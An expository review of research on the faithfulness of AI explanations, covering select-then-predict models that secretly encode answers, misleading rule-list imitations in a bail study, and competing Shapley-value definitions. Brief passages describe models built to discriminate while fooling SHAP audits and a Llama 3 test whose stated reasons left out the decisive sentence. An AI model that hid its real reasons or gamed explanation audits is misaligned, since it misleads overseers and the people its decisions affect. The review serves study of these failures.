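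A good faithfulness score also doesn't show that the model's reasons are good. Basu and Chakraborty warn against relying on these scores alone in high-stakes settings, because the model may be relying on a spurious correlation. The label people give a feature can also be wrong even when its score is right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of an internal variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The score correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, but the label leaves out gender. The paper calls this a failure of semantic faithfulness, which it treats as a separate requirement and checks with human annotators.

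Jacovi and Goldberg had good reason to keep people out of the measurement, since people would have approved of a bird-shaped heat map from an untrained network. But scores from removal and randomization tests therefore don't show what a reader will conclude from a feature attribution. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness score were poor predictors of whether attributions were useful to people.

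## The case that a faithful explanation can still misinform

Jacovi and Goldberg wanted people kept out of faithfulness tests, but in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) they argue that faithfulness alone is not enough, because people take more from an explanation than an account of what caused what.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument borrows from research on how people explain one another's behaviour. "She drank the water because she was thirsty" gives a cause, and it also ascribes a need and an aim to the drinker. They call the first part causal attribution and the second social attribution, which covers the beliefs, aims or reasons that a reader ascribes to whoever acted. People make social attributions even to things without minds. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers ascribed emotions and intentions to simple moving shapes. Someone who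 notices that a translation program always gives "doctor" a masculine form may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although the program contains no explicit beliefs.

People may treat highlighted text the same way. One reader may see the marked words as a summary the model made before deciding, while another may see them as evidence for a decision it had already made. Either interpretation of the model could be false.

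### Models that select words first

Jacovi and Goldberg tried out this idea on a kind of model that seemed to be faithful by design. A select-then-predict model consists of two networks. The selector reads the whole text and marks some of its words, and the predictor receives only the marked words:

$$m(x) = m_p\bigl(m_s(x) \odot x\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $m_s$ is the selector, $m_p$ is the predictor, and $\odot$ blanks out every unmarked word. The marks are a simple feature attribution that scores each word 1 or 0. Researchers accepted them as faithful because the predictor provably received only the marked words. In principle, this lets a developer tell whether an error came from selecting the wrong words or from misjudging the right ones, and it lets a person who disputes a decision point to something the selector left out.

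But the guarantee covers only the second step. The selector reads the whole input, and training rewards the two networks jointly for the right answer, so the selector can work out the answer itself and encode it in what it selects. It could mark words near the start of a review for "positive" and words near the end for "negative", or commas for one and full stops for the other. The predictor would then get the answer from the pattern without using what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

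*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case involving L2X, an explanation method that trains a selector and a predictor together. On images of handwritten digits, the selector could pass on only one pixel per image, yet the predictor identified the digit correctly 96 per cent of the time. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues also prove that if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes each extra feature, then the best solution to the training objective never selects more than one feature.

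Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such codes in text by training a separate network to predict a model's decision from the pattern of marks alone, without the words. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, chance accuracy is 25 per cent. The network reached 41.4 and 42.4 per cent for two models whose selector and predictor were trained together, and 35.4 per cent for FRESH, which trains them separately. Its accuracy on other tasks ranged from 69.1 per cent on film reviews, where chance is 50 per cent, to almost exactly chance on a set of medical questions. In a second experiment, the network received only the length of the marked text and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. On AG News, it predicted the same two models' decisions 46.8 and 47.7 per cent of the time, compared with 41.4 per cent when it received the same counts from the full articles.

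The marks therefore contain information about the decision, but as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses it. The pattern could have an innocent cause. If sports reports name the teams in the first line and business reports give the important figures further down, a selector that picked only relevant words would leave a different pattern for each category without using any code. The text experiments show that a leak is possible, and the digit experiment shows that training can exploit it.

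In the second failure, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the dominant selector, the marked word is readable but had nothing to do with the selector's decision. Their invented example is a mostly favourable review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, and has also learned to mark the kind of words people mark to justify an answer. People avoid giving a country as their reason, so the selector marks "disappointed", and the predictor returns "negative".

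On its own, "disappointed" is weaker evidence than "Iran", because reviewers also write "not disappointed". But if the selector marks it only after choosing "negative", the predictor learns that a marked "disappointed" reliably goes with that answer. Someone who reads the explanation will see an innocent mistake about one word and won't learn that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the decision.

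A dominant selector is harder to notice than a Trojan explanation. Marked commas look strange and may make people suspicious, but a person would also have chosen "disappointed."

### Matching the model to what readers expect

Jacovi and Goldberg respond by proposing a stronger requirement, aligned faithfulness. The explanation must accurately describe the causal steps behind the decision, and those steps must also fit the intentions that readers ascribe to the model. Readers' expectations depend on the task and on why they want the explanation.

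They apply this to highlights by listing claims that a reader might reasonably make. Readers who treat the marked words as a summary assume that the model selected them before deciding and that they contain everything that informed the decision. Readers who treat them as evidence assume that the model selected them afterwards and that they support its answer. A select-then-predict model can't guarantee either. If the selector has already worked out the answer, it isn't summarizing, and the words it selects caused the predictor's decision, so they aren't evidence for it. The summary reading would be safe only if the selector had no information about the task, and no model at the time met that condition.

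They propose a different order, predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor reads the full text and returns an answer, $\hat{y} = m_p(x)$.
2. The selector marks some words, $h$.
3. A check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone, $m_p(h \odot x) = \hat{y}$.

The selector can no longer influence the answer, and the model loses no accuracy. Select-then-predict models had made 33 to 199 per cent more errors on AG News than similarly designed models that read the full text.

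Many highlights would pass the check, and some are useless, such as a single "nice" in a long, mixed product review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore look for words that explain why the model gave one answer instead of another. In one example, the model had classified an article about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the model classified the article correctly. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the mistake, which gives a developer specific words to investigate.

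Jacovi and Goldberg write that their scheme makes dominant selectors impossible. It does stop the selector from determining the answer, but the selector can still hide the reason for that answer. Suppose the predictor classifies the full review as negative because of "Iran", and would also classify "disappointed" alone as negative. A highlight on "disappointed" then passes the check because the word is sufficient for the answer, but a reader who takes it as the reason is as badly informed as before. The scheme is aligned only with readers who treat a highlight only as supporting evidence. Whether people read highlights that way is an empirical question, and Jacovi and Goldberg based their list of expectations on their own reasoning.

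It is also unclear what process a reader of a heat map should imagine, because most models have no step that uses the map's scores. With a highlight, a network at least receives the marked words in a definite step. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that people may treat the strongest colours as a highlight, or the whole map as a set of comparisons between pairs of words.

### What readers have to fill in

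In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) try to say more exactly what people need from an explanation. Folk concepts are the everyday ideas people use to make sense of behaviour. The paper illustrates them with a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera caused the software to misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at the higher speed a hidden bump threw the car off the road.

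People sort such a story into four parts. The debris and the sign are representation causes, which affected how the software represented the world. The internal representation is the software's false record that the limit was 50. The bump is an external cause because it changed the outcome without changing what the software represented. A contrast case shows what a cause did by describing an alternative. Here, the software would have read the sign correctly with a clean camera.

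A feature attribution for a text identifies the words that influenced the model, but not what those words represented in the model or what they should be compared with. For example, suppose a model classifies "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the attribution marks "Mexican". One reader may think the model responded to the country and wonder how it would classify "Best Indian I've ever had!" Another may think it responded to the type of food and wonder about "Best fish I've ever had!" The two readers will expect different behavior from the model even though they saw the same score. Similarly, a reader who sees a high score on "she" may conclude that the model used the person's gender, when it used the pronoun only to identify who the sentence was about.

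An attribution score can be exactly right, with no hidden code or badly trained selector involved, and the reader still has to guess why the word mattered to the model. Jacovi and colleagues expect that readers will guess by imagining what they themselves would have seen in the word, which is a poor guide to how a neural network uses it.

Some evidence suggests that people want the missing contrast. In *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, Shen and Huang (2021) compared 218 papers on explaining language models with a bank of 43 questions that users might ask about AI systems, which other researchers had compiled with help from designers at IBM. Feature attribution was the most common form of explanation, at about 44 per cent of the total. Sixteen of the questions were about what a system doesn't do and why, such as why it predicted one thing instead of another, but only three papers focused on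 explanations of that kind. The count is rough and, if anything, favours attributions, because Shen and Huang credit them with showing what would happen if a feature took a different value. The Shapley value of +12 in the earlier example did not show this correctly.

Jacovi and colleagues did not test their account on readers, so it shows where misunderstanding could arise but not how often it does. They count an explanation as successful if it leaves the reader with a mental model, or working picture of the AI, that further observations don't contradict. They therefore conclude that faithfulness is useful but not necessary, though a study of bail decisions gives a reason to doubt this.

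### A close imitation that leaves out race

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied explanations that imitate a model with a short list of if-then rules. Developers often judge such explanations by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules give the same output as the model. Rule lists are not feature attributions, but they also show readers which features a model uses.

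Lakkaraju and Bastani first prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Suppose that $x_1$ is a feature people consider acceptable, $x_2$ is one they want to prohibit, and the two are always equal. The model returns 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the explanation returns 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$. The model and the explanation agree in every case that occurs, but the explanation doesn't mention the prohibited feature that the model uses.

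Real features are seldom identical, so a second result covers approximate matches. Let $L$ be the share of cases in which two rules disagree, $B$ the model, $E$ its best explanation of any kind, and $E_+$ an explanation that leaves out the prohibited features. Then

$$L(E_+, B) \le L(E, B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

where $\epsilon_R$ is how often $B$ disagrees with the best model that does without the prohibited features, and $\epsilon_A$ is the extra error from leaving those features out when explaining that second model. If other features, such as a postcode, nearly determine a person's race, both terms will be small and a close imitation that never mentions race will exist.

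For the experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about bail. They used records of about 32,000 defendants from American state courts, with 37 features each. The students most often named race and gender as features a model should not use, and prior jail time and failures to appear in court as features it should use. Lakkaraju and Bastani then deliberately built a bad model, which used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They also generated three lists of rules that imitated it.

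Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the imitations and then said whether they trusted the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
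| Imitation with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the difference between 70 and 88 per cent means little. The gap between those figures and the 10 per cent is much harder to put down to chance. In their written comments, the students mostly gave the presence or absence of race and gender as their reason. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but they evidently still took a feature's absence from the explanation to mean that the model did not use it.

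The six remaining students could query the model, for example by asking for its rules for defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The group is very small, but the result fits the suggestion by Jacovi and colleagues that people should be able to question a model and correct their understanding of it.

It also shows why faithfulness shouldn't be optional. A student who had seen the last list and then watched the model work would have found the rules correct in about 98 cases out of 100, even though their picture of the model was false on the point they cared about most.

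### The reply that these explanations are not faithful

Defenders of faithfulness can object that the bail rules were never faithful. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that an explanation may reproduce almost all of a model's outputs while using completely different features, and so not be faithful to what the model computes. The paper's example is the reverse of the bail study. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation could accurately imitate a model that never uses race and still include the rule that the model predicts arrest because a person is black.

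The objection succeeds against Lakkaraju and Bastani's result. In their two-feature proof, if both features equal 1 and only $x_2$ changes to −1, the model's output changes from 1 to 0, but the explanation predicts no change. The explanation is therefore unfaithful under any definition that covers changes to single features. The study is good evidence that fidelity is the wrong measure and that people draw conclusions from the absence of a feature, but it is not an example of a faithful attribution misleading anyone.

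This objection also applies to the failures of select-then-predict models. "Disappointed" accurately reports what the predictor received but not what the whole model relied on, since changing the unmarked word "Iran" would have reversed the answer. More recent work takes this stricter view. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes such explanations as unfaithful to the process that produced them, because inputs outside the selection control what gets selected. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar failure "unambiguously unfaithful".

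But this verdict depends on whether a highlight means that the predictor received only these words or that only these words affected the answer. For the Iran review, only the first is true. The stricter definition uses the second meaning, presumably because that is how people would understand a highlight. It preserves faithfulness as a standard by making the reader's expectation part of it, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for.

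Strict definitions of faithfulness also differ, and they can reject true explanations. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) requires an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary for the output, and measures faithfulness by the harmonic mean of the two. In the OR model with both features present, the explanation "$x_1$" is sufficient but not necessary, so it scores 0 even though $x_1$ was enough to produce the output. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations with high faithfulness on one measure can be unfaithful on another.

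The restaurant review example still holds despite this objection. If replacing "Mexican" with other words changes the output by exactly as much as its score predicts, the attribution is faithful by a strict standard, but readers still don't know whether the model responded to a country or a type of food. The case that faithfulness is not enough rests mainly on examples like this one, where the score is right but readers infer more than it supports.

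### Later work on hidden codes

Researchers have since made the most progress on the part of the problem they can measure without studying readers. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) begins with the requirements that explanations make sense to people and accurately reflect the model, but it formalizes only the second and leaves the first to further research.

Trojan explanations now have an exact definition that makes no mention of what users find intuitive. According to Puli and colleagues, an explanation is encoding if the choice of features gives information about the label $y$ beyond what the values of those features give:

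$$P(y \mid \text{selection is } v,\; x_v = a) \ne P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

Here $v$ is the set of selected features and $a$ is their values. In one of their examples, the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent coin flips. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 when $c = 1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 when $c = 0$. An explanation selects whichever of $a$ and $b$ is in use and never selects $c$. If we know only that $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. If we also know that the explanation selected $a$, we can infer that $c = 1$, and the probability rises to 0.9.

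This definition also covers whether the pattern of marks adds anything to the words. The AG News experiment measured only how much the pattern revealed. The definition also exposes another weakness in ROAR, the test that removes the selected features and retrains the model. In the coin-flip example, ROAR always removes the one input that determines the label, so the retrained model does no better than chance and the explanation gets a perfect score, even though the explanation never includes $c$.

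Jethani and colleagues proposed a test, EVAL-X, that uses a predictor trained on randomly chosen sets of features, so that the choice of features can't act as a code for the answer during training. But Hsia and colleagues deliberately built explanations of film reviews that encoded the answer in only ten words each, and these reached 83.7 per cent accuracy under EVAL-X, too high for the test to flag them. Puli and colleagues add a penalty for the extra information in the selection. They prove that a large enough penalty ranks any explanation that encodes below any that doesn't, though in practice the result depends on how well one can estimate that information.

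They used their test on Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They told the model to judge the sentiment and list every word it had based its judgment on. On more than 70 per cent of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. For "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", it listed only "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it", and only "resplendent" when it ended with the instruction to swap. A reader of the list would think the closing sentence didn't matter. The reviews were artificial, but nobody had trained the model to conceal anything.

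Azzolin and colleagues found the same kind of failure in graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule. They studied networks that select a few nodes as an explanation and then predict from those nodes. In their simplest task, the network classifies graphs by whether they have more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. A network can select the violet node when there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise, and so classify every graph correctly with an explanation that contains no red or blue nodes.

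Ordinary removal tests can miss this. If we delete everything except the green node, the graph has no blue nodes and no red ones, so blue isn't ahead. The network selects green again and returns the same answer, which makes the green node look sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues instead keep the explanation $R$ and restore different parts of the original graph $G$, looking for the largest change in the output of the network $f$:

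$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G), f(G')\bigr)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. Restoring more blue nodes than red ones exposes the false explanation. The researchers trained networks to give false explanations on this task. The test rejected about half of them with 50 attempts per graph and about 65 per cent with more attempts, while the ordinary removal test rejected between 12 and 32 per cent.

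The researchers also found false explanations in networks that nobody had trained to deceive, although they had chosen settings that favoured small explanations. One type of network classified images of digits with 87 per cent accuracy while selecting parts of the background as its explanations, and the new test rejected 99.5 per cent of them. Another type selected the digits themselves, and the test rejected only 2.4 per cent of its explanations. The test can wrongly reject faithful explanations, because a partly restored graph may be unlike anything in the network's training data. It also misses explanations that include all the relevant nodes along with irrelevant ones, which would still give readers a false idea of what mattered.

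## Shapley values and causal importance as answers to different questions

A highlight that hides a code is false, and a good enough test will expose it. Shapley values raise a different problem, because two scores for the same feature can differ and both be correct. In the model $x_1 - x_2^2$, changing the background moved a correct score from −3 to +12. Even with the same background, two people can compute different exact scores because they define a feature's absence differently. It is therefore too vague to call such scores "faithful" without saying which notion of importance they measure.

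*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how widely Shapley values for the same model can differ. The theorem often cited in their defense says that only one way of dividing a payoff satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, but it takes the payoff $v(S)$ as given. For a model, someone has to choose what replaces the missing features, and each choice produces its own Shapley values, which are unique only for that choice.

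### What replaces a missing feature

*InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the three most popular choices. The baseline version gives an absent feature one fixed reference value. The marginal version draws its value from the background distribution and ignores the features that are present. The conditional version draws only from cases that match the features that are present:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

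Here $x_S$ is the actual values of the features in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ is random values for the others. The two formulas agree when the features are independent, which they almost never are in real data. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census records. For someone who has never married, the marginal version may fill in the missing family relationship with "husband" and evaluate the model on a never-married husband. The conditional version would draw the relationship from other people who have never married.

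A reader can't tell from the name "Shapley value" which version produced a score. In 2019, Frye and colleagues described the marginal version as standard, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version has become standard.

### The copied feature

A simple example of the difference is a model that returns its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, on data where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Both features average 0, and both equal 1 in the case we want to explain.

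| Features present | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ in one row. With only $x_2$ present, the marginal version draws $x_1$ from the whole population and gets 0 on average. The conditional version draws $x_1$ from cases where $x_2 = 1$, where $x_1$ is always 1, so it gets 1. Averaging over the two orders of adding the features gives marginal scores of (1, 0) and conditional scores of (½, ½).

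The conditional column is the same as for the OR model, where either feature was enough to produce the output. Here either feature is enough to predict the output, although the model uses only one of them.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call marginal scores true to the model, because they credit only inputs that the model uses, and conditional scores true to the data, because they spread credit over every feature that carries the relevant information. They argue that neither kind of score is right in general and that the choice depends on what people want to know.

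A drawback of being true to the model is that the scores can change when we write the same model differently. Let $g(x_1, x_2) = 100x_1 - 99x_2$. Since the features are always equal, $g$ returns the same output as $f$ on every case that can occur. Its conditional scores are still (½, ½), but its marginal scores are (100, −99). Someone reading the marginal scores would picture two large effects that nearly cancel. That describes the formula accurately, but it makes no difference to anyone whose data the model processes. *InstaSHAP* makes the general criticism that baseline and marginal methods overemphasize a model's algebraic structure at the expense of the statistical structure. However, if a typing error made $x_2$ differ from $x_1$, $g$ would go badly wrong and $f$ would not, and only the marginal scores would have shown this risk in advance.

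Conditional scores can mislead too. Suppose $x_1$ is a postcode and $x_2$ is race. An auditor who sees the conditional scores (½, ½) may accuse the bank of feeding race into its model, which it didn't do. But an auditor who sees the marginal scores (1, 0) may make a worse mistake and conclude that the model treats applicants of different races alike. The law students in the bail study drew this kind of conclusion when race was missing from a list of rules. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues for conditional scores because marginal ones can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive features.

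### Three experiments on the choice

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. They left body mass index out of the model. Its marginal score was zero, as it should be for a feature the model never receives. But when they scored it along with the other four features, its conditional score was not zero, and the other features' scores shrank to compensate.

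In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues explained a model that predicts whether borrowers on the site LendingClub will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the population average. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when the ranking used marginal Shapley values. They take this as evidence that refused applicants need marginal values.

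The result was close to inevitable, though. In a linear model with coefficient $\beta_i$ and mean $\mu_i$, the marginal score is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

and this is also exactly how much the log odds fall when one sets feature $i$ to its mean. The experiment confirms that marginal scores predict edits to the model's inputs. An applicant, however, has to change their life, and paying off one loan may alter several inputs at once.

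The third experiment favoured the conditional version. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a lasso, a kind of linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because a dropped gene could still get credit through its correlation with a kept one. But marginal scores recovered about as many genes when the model was an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours. A biologist can therefore avoid being misled by the lasso's arbitrary choice between similar genes without using conditional scores.

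### Causes of the output and causes in the world

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is a better account of a model than the conditional one. They criticize the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. SHAP's creators had defined $v(S)$ by the conditional formula but approximated it by the marginal one because that was easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that it was already correct and that the definition was wrong.

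Their argument separates a true feature of a person or object from the number that someone enters into the program. Usually the two are equal, but they don't have to be. A clerk can type a higher income into the form without making the applicant any richer, and nothing else on the form will change. To find out what causes the program's output, we should intervene on the inputs in the way the clerk does. Causal theory writes such an intervention as $do(\cdot)$. Setting the inputs in $S$ to chosen values leaves the other inputs with their usual distribution, so

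$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal version. The only causal fact this needs is that inputs cause outputs, which nobody disputes. In the copied-feature example, typing a new value for $x_2$ does nothing, so a score of ½ for $x_2$ is wrong as a statement about what causes the output.

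Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, but it is much weaker than their argument about interventions. They used linear models on artificial data with three and ten features, and on randomly chosen sets of four measurements from a collection of smartphone movement data. Marginal scores came closer than conditional scores to $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which they treated as the correct answer. That formula is the marginal score itself, so a supporter of the conditional version would not accept it as the standard.

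The argument also concerns only the program. Janzing and colleagues state that they leave open how the true features affect each other. Much of the literature calls marginal scores "interventional", so a reader could easily take an interventional score for income to mean the effect of earning more.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how badly such a reading can go wrong even when the data are perfect. In their example, doctors measure a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose follows the rule

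$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is carbohydrate intake, which averages 60, $Y$ is 1 for the 15 per cent of patients who have diabetes, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on whether anyone has diabetes. Yet the conditional Shapley values for $C$ are negative when $C$ is high, as if a large breakfast protected people.

This is because a big breakfast can account for a high glucose reading without diabetes. At a reading of 125, the rule above gives a probability of diabetes of about 96 per cent if the patient ate only 20 units of carbohydrate, and about 3 per cent if the patient ate 60. A good model should therefore lower its estimate after a big breakfast, and its marginal score for $C$ would also be negative. That score is true to both the model and the data, but a reader who drew a dietary lesson from it would still be misled.

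To remedy this, Martin and Haufe propose intervening on the other features when scoring one of them, instead of observing their values. If someone sets $G$ by hand, it no longer carries evidence about breakfast or diabetes, and $C$ gets a score of zero. That score is the right answer about diabetes, but it would be a poor guide to the model, which needs data on breakfast to use the reading correctly.

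### Causal and asymmetric scores

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply the intervention to the world instead of to the form. Their version sets the features in $S$ to their actual values and lets the consequences spread to the absent features before the model sees them:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The formula looks like the one from Janzing and colleagues, but $X$ now refers to the true features, which may cause one another. If raising $x_2$ would raise $x_1$, $x_2$ gets credit for the change in $x_1$.

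Frye and colleagues had earlier kept the conditional payoff but averaged over fewer orders. An ordinary Shapley value gives every order the same weight, while an asymmetric Shapley value uses only those in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about later features, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds. This breaks symmetry, the condition that features with identical contributions get identical scores. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is often undesirable because, if one feature completely determines another, we may want to give all the credit to the first. They also describe a version that puts effects first, for people who want to identify immediate causes.

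The example of the copied feature shows how much the answer then depends on the world. Every row has the same model, $f = x_1$, and the same data.

| Why the features match | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| Something else causes both | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |

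In the second row, setting $x_2$ to 1 makes $x_1$ equal 1, so $x_2$ gets a causal score of ½ even though the model doesn't use it. Heskes and colleagues split every score into a direct part, which passes straight into the model, and an indirect part, which passes through other features, so they can label this effect as indirect. The asymmetric score gives $x_2$ credit for the whole output. In the last row, neither feature causes the other, so the asymmetric version has no cause to put first. It then uses the conditional scores, which give $x_2$ credit even though changing it would have no effect. Heskes and colleagues regard this as an error in the method.

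A model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., illustrates how marginal, asymmetric and causal Shapley values differ. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and the causal values divided it between season and temperature.

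Heskes and colleagues find the causal account the most natural of the three and cite psychological theories about how people judge causes. They didn't test this with readers, and they say that user studies should check whether the scores suit people's needs. The theories don't all support the causal account, since some research suggests that people blame the first event in a chain, which would favour the asymmetric scores.

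A census example from Frye and colleagues shows why someone might want asymmetric Shapley values. A neural network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with 85 per cent accuracy. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. Frye and colleagues then placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex now had the largest score, equivalent to roughly 3 per cent of the accuracy. This is substantial because always guessing the lower income would already be right for 76 per cent of people. The model took little from sex directly because marital status, occupation and working hours carried much of the same information.

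Both methods require knowledge that the data can't supply. Frye and colleagues' method needs a partial order, a list of which features come before which others, and it can be as crude as the one for the census. Heskes and colleagues' method also needs an order, and where features have no order between them, the user must say whether they are related because they affect each other or because they share a hidden cause. For the bicycles, the order was the long-term trend, then season, then all the weather variables. The method also has to estimate how the features vary together, and Heskes and colleagues assumed a multivariate normal distribution for this.

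An error in the assumed causal order can change asymmetric Shapley values. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is 1. When the output is 1, each flip scores ¼. If a user declares that the first flip precedes the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and ½, even though the first flip has no influence on the second. Causal Shapley values don't change here. Heskes and colleagues recommend the asymmetric version mainly where events have a clear order in time.

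### Objections to the whole approach

Kumar and colleagues regard the choice between marginal and conditional scores as a catch-22. Marginal scores share the weakness of removal tests, because they depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. If a developer adds a third feature defined as $x_3 = x_1 x_2$, computing marginal scores will involve running the model on impossible inputs where $x_3$ has some other value. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, so that the explanations looked fair.

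Conditional scores avoid impossible inputs but depend on which features are listed. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a general model with a redundant feature. For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent coin flips, the model returns $A \times B$, and we want to explain its output when both are 1. The average output is ¼, so the scores must sum to ¾, and each feature gets ⅜. If we add $C$, an exact copy of $B$, the score for $A$ rises to 5/12, while $B$ and $C$ get ⅙ each. $B$ loses more than half its score, and $B$ and $C$ together now score less than $A$. If $B$ is a sensitive feature such as race, two honest auditors of the same model could disagree about how much it matters because only one of them listed the copy.

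Sundararajan and Najmi are more critical of the conditional version. They trained a model to predict the progress of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional method also gave scores to the other seven. They warn that someone checking for fairness could wrongly conclude that a model is sensitive to a forbidden feature.

They also found that conditional scores can fail when computed directly from data. The computation averages the outputs of people who match the person on the features present. But if every one of a person's measurements is unique, as a precise blood reading may be, nobody else matches on any feature. Whichever feature comes first then accounts for the entire gap from the average output, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes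 data would therefore give sex and body mass index identical scores. Accepting near matches fixes this, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

Sundararajan and Najmi propose the baseline version of Shapley values, for which they prove a uniqueness theorem about the model itself. This version always gives an unused feature a score of zero, and the baseline can be chosen to suit the reader. For a refused borrower, one could choose a baseline of the same age, so that age also scores zero and the explanation covers only what the borrower can change. But Sundararajan and Najmi admit that readers then have to keep the baseline in mind, and that sometimes no single baseline is compelling.

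Defenders of conditional scores consider it a strength that the method can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues reply that requiring a score of zero for unused features isn't always helpful, because a biologist wants to know about every informative gene, including those that one particular model happened to drop. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing conditional scores, argues that marginal scores lead to misleading conclusions when features depend strongly on each other, because they rely on the model's outputs for implausible inputs, which have little practical relevance.

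Better estimation partly addresses the problem of unique measurements, and the 2026 work on tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables of data, is an attempt at it. But the scores then depend on a second model of how the features vary together, and a reader of the scores can't see that model's mistakes.

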